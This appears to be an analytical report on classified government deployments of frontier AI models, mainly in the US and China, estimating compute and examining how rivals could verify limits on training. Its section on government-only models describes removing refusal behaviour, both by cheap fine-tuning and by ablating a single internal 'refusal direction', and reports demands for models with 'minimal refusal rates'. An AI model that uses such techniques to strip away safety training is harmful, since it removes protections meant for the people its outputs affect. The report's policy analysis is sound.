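# Classified government deployments of frontier AI models and the transparency needed for mutual restraint

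## What are classified AI deployments, and what would rivals need to check?

A classified AI deployment is an AI model running on a government network that handles secret information and has no connection to the public internet. The United States now puts the most capable general-purpose commercial models, or close relatives of them, on such networks. Some researchers have proposed that rival states, chiefly the United States and China, refrain from building AI beyond some level of power. Such restraint lasts only if each side can find out, at least roughly, what the other is building. Secret deployments make this harder. They may rule out checking altogether, or a state may still be able to show that it is keeping to a limit without revealing its secret work.

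On 24 November 2025, Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). Amazon says the construction will add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity across its Top Secret and Secret cloud regions and GovCloud, its cloud for government work below those levels, but it gives only one figure for all three. It also offers the agencies one service for training and customizing models and another for running them. Even with a fair estimate of the power one of these buildings draws, an analyst in Beijing could not tell from satellite photographs whether the machines inside were summarising intercepted messages for intelligence officers or training a model stronger than any on the market.

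The US Army's plans could make military and commercial computing even harder to tell apart. In March 2026 the government chose two developers, the Carlyle Group and CyrusOne, for very large data centers on federal land in Texas and Utah, as Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) reports. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* gives the terms, citing an Army spokesperson. Private firms finance, build and run both sites, the Army receives computing instead of cash as rent, and the developers may sell the excess commercially. The same site may then run a retailer's chatbot and a simulation of drone swarms. The Texas site, at Fort Bliss, would draw three gigawatts, more than all 460,000 customers of the local utility combined. In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine bases, and *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private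 AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the Army will not consider a data center without power generation attached. If a site generates its own electricity, the local utility may have little information to share about it.

### Models, weights and secret networks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that data passes through layers of simple processing units, that each weight sets the strength of a connection between units, and that training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or modify the model without the developer's involvement.

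In pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model and takes less computing. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller body of material, such as radiological images for a hospital or internal reports for an agency. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, which does not change its weights.

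That distinction is less clear in practice. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Much of the computing in such a training run therefore goes into producing answers, as it does in inference.

The Defense Department grades cloud services by "impact level". IL6 covers data up to Secret, and IL7 is the department's label for more sensitive environments. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* lists the requirements for IL6: dedicated machines in approved buildings, citizenship restrictions on staff, and a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet, the department's network for secret information. The provider must physically separate this hardware from that of customers outside the federal government, but can use software to separate one military mission from another.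 This difference matters to a rival because moving a commercial tenant's chips into the secret enclave would require physical work on the site, whereas an operator could switch chips already inside from answering analysts' questions to a training run without changing any hardware.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a way to manage a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as probably the most widely discussed proposal for managing such a race.

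The argument is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure those rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, write that Russia would take no solace in such a promise from the United States. The most plausible route to this lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. A recursion might also escape its makers' control, which gives even allies grounds to object. AI projects are also vulnerable to sabotage. Their data centers are too large and produce too much heat to hide easily underground, their chips depend on a fragile supply chain, and most companies protect their secrets poorly. Rival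 states therefore have the motive and the means to stop a bid for dominance, whether by quietly degrading a training run or by destroying a data center, and a state that expects this should hesitate to make one.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two require different verification. A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to strike back, so it needs to know that an attack has taken place and who launched it. Under MAIM, a state strikes first, sabotaging a rival's project before the project succeeds. That state has to judge from a distance what the rival's computers are doing and how close they are to a result it would find intolerable.

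Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore devote a section to keeping the regime stable. They want states to clarify the ladder of escalation, build data centers far from cities, and distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses, so that data centers running consumer chatbots are not attacked. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so that states need not rely on spies alone to decide whether an attack is justified. They liken this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, and suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site without disclosing its secrets. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective without verification, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would do the same.

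Critics dispute several steps in this argument. Jason Ross Arnold thinks rivals see too little of each other's projects for the arrangement to be stable. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, and that transparency would in any case let states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Their second point is stronger, because the first rests on forecasts that nobody can yet test. But if the red line must be well short of a recursion, states will have to define it by ordinary measures, such as training compute or test scores, and ordinary military projects will come much closer to it.

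### The case for military AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep states competitive. It recommends that they bring AI into their armed forces, including drones and command systems, because a military that neglects the technology will fall behind one that adopts it. This doesn't conflict with the paper's other aims, because a military that uses an existing model to sort satellite images isn't seeking world domination, and a rival that understood this would have no reason to attack.

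Rivals would find a classified deployment difficult to interpret. States are least willing to show their military systems, so each new deployment adds a site that other states must judge tolerable or intolerable on less evidence than they have for a commercial one. Its security could also alarm them. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI development against sabotage in ways that others could read as a drastic escalation, but a classified network is already hardened because it is closed and run by vetted staff, and at Fort Bliss it would stand on an army base. Such a site would mostly lack the lax security that makes commercial laboratories easy targets for foreign intelligence. Fort Bliss also adjoins El Paso, a city of more than half a million people, although the proposal calls for remote sites.

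A government could answer that it hardens these networks to protect its military data, and that any benefit to a hidden training run is incidental. This may well be true, but a government with a hidden training run would say the same thing. The two recommendations are therefore compatible only if there is some way to back up the answer.

### Scale, capability and use

Depending on the limit, a rival might want to verify how much computing power goes into a model, what the model can do, or how its owner uses it.

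Scale is the easiest of these to define. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run is roughly

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r the operations per second that each could perform at its peak, u the fraction of that peak it achieves, and t the length of the run in seconds. Take, purely for illustration, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, working at 40 percent of it. In 90 days they perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. If two states had agreed on a threshold of 10^26, these chips could pass it in 29 days. That is the breakout time, the time a state needs to pass the threshold once it decides to break the agreement.

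An outsider who can estimate N and r can therefore calculate the most training a site could have done. These estimates don't show how much training it actually did, because answering questions also uses operations. If a tenth of the operations in those 90 days went to training, the training total is 3 × 10^25 and the state has kept well within the limit, but if half did, the state has broken it. The power supply and building size would be the same in both cases.

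The obvious ways of telling the two kinds of work apart do poorly against a government that wants to hide. Large training runs stand out because they occupy thousands of chips for many days, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this sign as weak between states, where a single customer controls all the work and can split a large job into small, innocent-looking ones. Training chips also exchange data in a distinctive pattern, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that this traffic stays on the internal network, and that an operator can remove the faint traces outside by disconnecting the training network from the internet. Classified networks are already disconnected, for reasons unrelated to arms control. Power draw may be more promising. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) builds a detector for training that works from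 a meter outside the chips, but its data are simulated because real measurements were lacking, and the operator would still have to allow the meter to be installed.

Capability is closer to what rivals fear, and it has become less closely tied to scale. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers used to improve their models mostly by making them larger and spending more on initial training. Since January 2025, the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A state could therefore keep to a limit on pre-training and still field a model that grows more dangerous every few months. A limit on capability would catch this, but checking it requires testing the model, which for a secret model means access to what the state is hiding. Outsiders can at least put bounds on scale without that access. The tests are also imperfect, and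 according to the same report, results before deployment often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

Limits on use raise different questions from limits on scale and capability, which are the subject here. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might commit to not trampling other countries with powerful AI, for instance by writing respect for their sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. It acknowledges that present training methods sometimes fail to produce the behaviour developers intend. The way a model is used can also be alarming even when its scale is not. Mother Jones reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote in a legal filing in support of the developer xAI that the department used xAI's model Grok to "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". An adversary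 might well want to forbid that, but a limit on training would not prevent it, since a finished model can do such work without any change to its weights.

### Restraint with and without an agreement

States can arrive at such limits tacitly or by negotiation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the threat of sabotage as a deterrence regime based on norms, in which states hold back without a formal agreement because they expect to suffer if they don't. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, and they see some value in vagueness. They observe that American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems keen to find out the exact threshold. A negotiated limit has to specify its threshold, its exceptions and who may carry out inspections.

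Secrecy causes different problems under tacit restraint than under a negotiated limit. Under tacit restraint, the watching state relies on national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and spies), and it alone decides how much suspicion is enough to act on. The watched state has no agreed way to clear itself. If it has a classified data center that might be training a stronger model, the watching state may assume the worst, and a mistake can end in sabotage or war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that poor visibility and the chance of sudden breakthroughs would plausibly push states towards early or miscalculated escalation, although they blame this on the race and not on MAIM. Under a negotiated limit, the state with the secrets can choose what to show and how, but it must produce evidence rather than leave the other side to guess. If there is a false alarm, the other side can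 ask questions or visit before it does anything worse.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that under nuclear arms control, states watched one another with their own satellites and also agreed on shared verification. It recommends combining better visibility with limits on AI infrastructure, so that breakout takes longer. In the illustration above, halving the number of chips would give a rival 58 days' warning instead of 29. Classified building programmes shorten that warning. A state that buys another 100,000 chips for its analysts halves its breakout time, whatever its intentions.

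## Which frontier models run on classified networks?

US military analysts use versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a platform run by Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. They previously depended on Anthropic's Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Six more companies have agreements to supply the same networks. China's armed forces also appear to be adopting their country's leading models, but far less is public about which ones and where.

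### The American deployments

Claude was the first frontier model on classified government networks, or nearly the first. According to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic's claim to be the first AI company with frontier models on those networks dates to June 2024. A month earlier, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 to intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet, though the agencies still had to test and approve it. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains that Anthropic relied on Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for the secure software and servers, under a deal made in 2024.

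By March 2025 the Defense Department was using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic didn't announce Claude Gov until June 2025, about three months into its military use. A supplier may have ordinary commercial reasons for such a delay, but a rival that relied on announcements would have been three months behind, about three times the 29-day breakout time in the earlier illustration.

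In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* notes that only Anthropic's models were then part of the department's classified work. The contract values are a poor measure of the scale of the work. Harris and Cho put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $14 billion in February 2026 and above $47 billion by May, so even the full $200 million, spread over the contract's two years, would have been less than one percent of its revenue.

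GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's best-known AI service, handles only unclassified work, though people easily mistake it for the classified deployments. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, and that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest tier for sensitive but unclassified data. Most of the published usage figures concern this service. More than 1.3 million staff tried it in its first five months, and the Pentagon says they deployed hundreds of thousands of "agents", AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Yet in September an official told DefenseScoop that he could not build agents on it, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems. Features may vary between users, or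 the Pentagon may count very simple tools as agents. Either way, the number of agents is a poor guide to how much computing the military uses.

OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks at the end of February 2026, just as the Pentagon's relations with Anthropic collapsed. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release published on 1 May by the War Department (the Defense Department's second name since September 2025), announces agreements with eight companies for both IL6 and IL7: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI in February), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle.

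The eight companies do different jobs, though the Pentagon calls them all "frontier artificial intelligence companies". OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have their own frontier models. Reflection is a newer startup backed by NVIDIA, which is mainly a chip maker. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle matter here chiefly because they run data centers. On the day, Michael described the group more precisely as a mix of open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies.

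An agreement also did not mean that a model was already running. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, some of the companies were on contract and others were still settling the details. It adds that the Pentagon gave neither starting dates nor payments. The network labels are also a little vague. DefenseScoop describes IL7 as the tier for top secret and other highly sensitive data, while Breaking Defense calls it a "semi-official term". An analyst in Beijing could learn the names of the eight companies and the two network labels from the release, but not which version of which model was in use on either network.

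### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was missing from the May list because it and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones. As of January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

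The Pentagon held that the armed forces, acting within the law, should decide how to use what they buy. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Commanders also don't want to discover mid-operation that a supplier objects, and a department with only one supplier is in a weak position if that happens. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help move the military to another vendor.

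On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate statutes.

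Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, although the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other 2–1. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's view that weighing the risks of a new technology fell within Hegseth's responsibility.

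The rulings differ partly because the two statutes define a supply chain risk differently. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the D.C. Circuit did not require a finding of malice. It was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it. The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed.

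The military meanwhile kept using Claude. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors, and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites several people familiar with the matter who said Claude was still being used in Maven in late September or the first days of October, including in operations against Iran. On 5 October the Pentagon said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

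Both accounts of Maven could be right if Michael meant the main contracts and the BBC's sources meant leftover uses, or they could conflict. Outsiders could not establish whether the product was running on the military's main intelligence platform, even though it was well known and the dispute took place in a country with a free press and two open lawsuits. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the ban.

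As of November 2026, the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, so the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude from its systems. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged it on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Michael still calls Anthropic a supply chain risk. Asked on television on 20 November whether the Pentagon uses Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Taken literally, that is a narrower claim than the October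 statement, but an offhand reply is weak evidence.

### Who operates what

A classified deployment usually involves at least four parties. The developer trains the model and delivers it. A cloud provider such as AWS or Microsoft runs the servers in the classified enclave. An integrator such as Palantir connects the model to the agency's data and gives analysts an interface. The agency owns the data, decides who may see it, and acts on the results.

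German describes an arrangement in which software first searches a library of secret reports that contains only what the analyst asking the question is cleared to read. If the analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software passes the relevant passages to a commercial model on a secure server. The model writes an answer, and the system can then delete both the question and the reply. The secrets never enter the model's weights, because this everyday kind of classified work is inference and involves no training. An analyst who works on Iraq therefore cannot extract the names of agents in China, which are in neither the model nor the library that analyst can search.

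Smaller firms provide supporting services. Unstructured converts classified files into a form that the software can search. Ask Sage sells an interface that 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies use to query several companies' models.

The division of labour also determines who could give evidence of compliance with a limit. Anthropic knows how much computing went into Claude Gov before delivery, but very little about what happens to the model afterwards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The government first argued that Anthropic kept a back door into the deployed system, but later abandoned the claim. A developer could therefore vouch for the size of the model it supplied, but not for any further training by the customer.

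The cloud provider is better placed to check a limit on the scale of training. It knows how many chips are in the enclave and how much electricity they use, and it may be able to see that thousands of them have worked on a single job for a month, without knowing what the job was for. The integrator and the agency can read the actual questions and answers, which are the most sensitive evidence and the least useful for checking such a limit. This helps verification somewhat, because the people who hold the relevant evidence are mostly not the people who hold the secrets. However, the cloud provider's staff work under security clearances, and their customer is the government under suspicion.

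Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so an agency can copy a model onto its own network without telling the developer. The developer may then not know about the deployment and be unable to confirm it. Michael described open-source models as a new effort for the Pentagon, so American deployments may become harder to track.

### How much computing stands behind them

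The May press release gives no figure for the computing power behind the eight agreements. The best public clue is Amazon's plan to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts for government customers. AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017, and has since added a second of each, so the new construction extends a system that predates Claude. Amazon planned to break ground only in 2026, so the 1.3 gigawatts doesn't include the capacity analysts have today.

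Figures from a commercial data center can be used to estimate how many chips a given amount of power could run. Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, has over 220,000 graphics processors and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At the same ratio, 1.3 gigawatts would power about 950,000 chips.

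Under the assumptions of the earlier example, 950,000 chips would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in three days. But the 1.3 gigawatts also cover GovCloud, which is unclassified. If a third of the capacity went to secret regions, the breakout time would be nine days. Even if only a tenth did, it would be 30 days, about the same as for the 100,000 chips in the earlier example.

These figures are upper bounds on training speed, and probably generous ones. They assume that every chip joins a single training run, but Amazon will spread the capacity over several regions and serve other customers. It plans to install its own Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's, and some of the capacity is for conventional scientific simulation. Two buildings with the same electricity supply can also differ a good deal in how fast they could train a frontier model. Tom's Hardware reports that Colossus 1's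 mixture of chip types made it inefficient for training, and Anthropic now leases the whole site, primarily to serve its own customers.

A rival might also ask whether ordinary government work needs this much computing. Chat does not, judging by GenAI.mil, which received "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If there were 50 million prompts, the model read and wrote a total of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each, and each token took 4 × 10^11 operations, the total would be 10^23 operations. A chip running at a tenth of the illustration's peak of 10^15 operations per second would take about a billion seconds to do that, so fewer than 100 chips could have done the work in five months. Even if these guesses are too low by a factor of 100, 8,000 chips would be enough.

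Other uses take far more computing power than chat. An agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one task, and Amazon expects its government customers to process satellite imagery, design drugs and run simulations. Such work could plausibly fill a large data center. But a rival cannot confirm that it does by counting users, and chat would leave enough of the planned capacity unused for a large training run.

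The government's share of computing capacity is modest compared with the commercial industry's. SpaceX alone had 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. The article also counts up to 8.5 gigawatts of additional capacity that Anthropic has announced and at least 18 for OpenAI. The Army's planned site at Fort Bliss would draw more than twice as much power as Amazon's entire government expansion, though private tenants may use part of it. Most of the country's chips that a government could use to break a limit are therefore outside its classified networks. But those networks are still large enough for a government to break such a limit using them alone, and an agreement that left them out would have to account for that.

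### The Chinese record

China's military does not appear to publish anything like the Pentagon's list of companies and networks, so outsiders have to rely on tenders, patents, research papers and arms makers' claims. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had built ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence. They had based it on Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published.

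DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, soon became the more common name. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and its associated defence industry. That October, Reuters reviewed tenders itself and found about a dozen from PLA bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. The two counts need not conflict, because the official's covered a much wider set of organisations. The smaller count is a more reliable measure of the PLA's own interest, since the official was also making a case against DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had meanwhile shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself.

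A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether a supplier delivered the system, whether it worked, or whether anyone put it on a classified network. A mention of DeepSeek may refer to a small model for office paperwork or to the largest one the company makes. Vendors also have an incentive to put a fashionable name in their brochures. The evidence supports the claim that parts of the PLA want Chinese frontier models and have tried to use them, but it isn't enough to compile a dated list of deployments like the American one.

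Even the Chinese government may not have such a list. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so a military institute can install one without a contract, and the developer may not know. An inspector trying to reconstruct the record would have to start with the computers. There seems to be no public figure for the PLA's AI computing comparable to Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for China, even roughly.

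The United States and China would enter a negotiation with different amounts of public information about each other's classified computing. A Chinese analyst can start from public company names, court records and a planned capacity in gigawatts. An American analyst without access to secret intelligence has a few dozen procurement notices, though American intelligence agencies presumably know more than the newspapers do. If both states declared their classified computing on identical terms, China would reveal more that was not already known. Beijing could reasonably consider that a disadvantage, and Washington could just as reasonably answer that a limit it cannot check in China is not worth signing.

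## How does a government-only model differ, and how much computing does it need?

A government-only version of a frontier model can be a commercial model with new instructions or a model that exists nowhere else. A limit on training compute would not affect the first kind but might prohibit the second. Public documents rarely show which kind a government has. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists what these models do better than the public ones, but not how Anthropic improved them or how much computing that took. Outsiders can still estimate roughly how much computing each kind of adaptation would need, and the amounts differ by a factor of more than a million.

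### The size of a training run

The formula given earlier starts from the hardware: chips × operations per second × utilization × time. A second formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training material. The six comes from the arithmetic on each weight. For every token, the chips multiply each weight by a number and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Inference skips that last step and so needs only about 2 × P operations per token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for those P counts only the active ones.

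DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 for anyone to check one formula against the other. V3 has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported about 2.7 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, the version of NVIDIA's H100 chip made for export to China. Both figures can be right if each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is a believable rate at roughly a third of the chip's peak.

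Assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses, would therefore take about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the ratio at Colossus 1, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 290 chips, or 36 eight-chip servers, and draw about 0.4 megawatts.

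Newer chips reduce these figures. A chip from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 and needs around 2 kilowatts, including cooling. The larger run would therefore take about 11,600 Blackwell chips and 23 megawatts.

The largest commercial training runs already use well over 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Developers seldom publish the figure, and estimates for 2026 are rougher still. Epoch found that the compute used in the largest runs had been growing by a factor of four to five each year, which would bring it to between 2 and 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026. Growth may have slowed, since Epoch thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A run of 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 operations would occupy 58,000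 to 290,000 Blackwell chips for 100 days and draw about 120 to 580 megawatts.

### Copies, instructions and refusals

The simplest classified deployment is a copy of a finished model. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Venado serves all the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration. OpenAI had already trained o3, so copying it to Venado required no additional training compute. The same is true when an agency downloads an open-weight model.

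Venado itself could do some training. It has 2,560 graphics processors, each roughly as fast as an H100. On the assumptions above, they would take 11 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and about three years to reach 10^26.

An operator can also alter how a model behaves without changing its weights. Most deployed models receive a standing set of instructions before each user's question, and separate programs called classifiers often screen the questions and answers. The operator can rewrite the instructions or switch off a classifier without retraining the model.

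Some of the "military-tuned" models of September 2026 may not have been retrained at all. DefenseScoop used that phrase above an article by Vincent, who calls the models on GenAI.mil, the unclassified service, "government-tuned". When ChatGPT Mil joined that service, Vincent reported that the Pentagon described it as offering "a familiar commercial experience" that is "tailored to warfighter needs". Its core features are chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up with their own instructions. OpenAI could deliver all of these without retraining the model. It may have retrained the model anyway, but the word "tuned" is weak evidence that it did.

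Models also refuse some requests because their developers trained them to, and changing that behavior usually means changing the weights. A public model might refuse to work with a document marked secret, which would make it useless to an intelligence analyst who needs help with such documents. Anthropic says that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

This training needs very little computing. Suppose a developer writes 50,000 examples of the desired behaviour, each 1,000 tokens long, and trains a model on them once. If the model has 200 billion active weights, as assumed in the earlier estimate of GenAI.mil's chat traffic, the training takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in 25 minutes. Even this may be unnecessary. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that a single direction in each model's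 internal activity governed refusal. Removing it suppressed most refusals without further training.

Whether OpenAI has supplied such a model is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to test and refine. The document defines them as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said that it was not the final version. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text under it. The Pentagon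 evidently wanted a model that rarely refuses, but outsiders can't tell what kind of model it received.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company keeps full control of its safety software on the classified network and doesn't supply "guardrails off" models. Eight days before that agreement, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. The two accounts concern different networks, so both may be accurate. OpenAI's statement would also be true of a model that refuses less than the public ChatGPT but still has some safety training.

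### Fine-tuning on secret documents

Models usually retrieve classified documents without retaining their contents. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a further step, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relies on MIT Technology Review's interview with an American defense official. Developers would train a copy of a model on classified material inside an accredited data center. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. The report does not show that any such training has taken place.

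A model trained on an agency's secret reports can learn the agency's vocabulary and connect facts across thousands of documents, which a search over a few retrieved passages does badly. But the weights then contain the secrets, and a well-chosen question may extract them. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German that this was "kind of a Catch-22", because a model with enough secret material to be useful contains too much. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments, and a single model trained on all of them would give every user access to every compartment.

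A developer could avoid this by training a small, separate set of additional weights for each compartment and loading it only for people with the right clearance. An agency would then tend to run many small training jobs instead of one large one.

Each of these jobs would need only a modest amount of computing. Twenty million pages, at 500 tokens a page, come to 10 billion tokens. Training the 200-billion-weight model on them once takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or one day on about 350 H100s. A hundred compartments of that size would together need 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To use 10^24 FLOP on a single compartment, an agency would have to find 1.7 billion pages or train on fewer pages many times, which soon stops helping.

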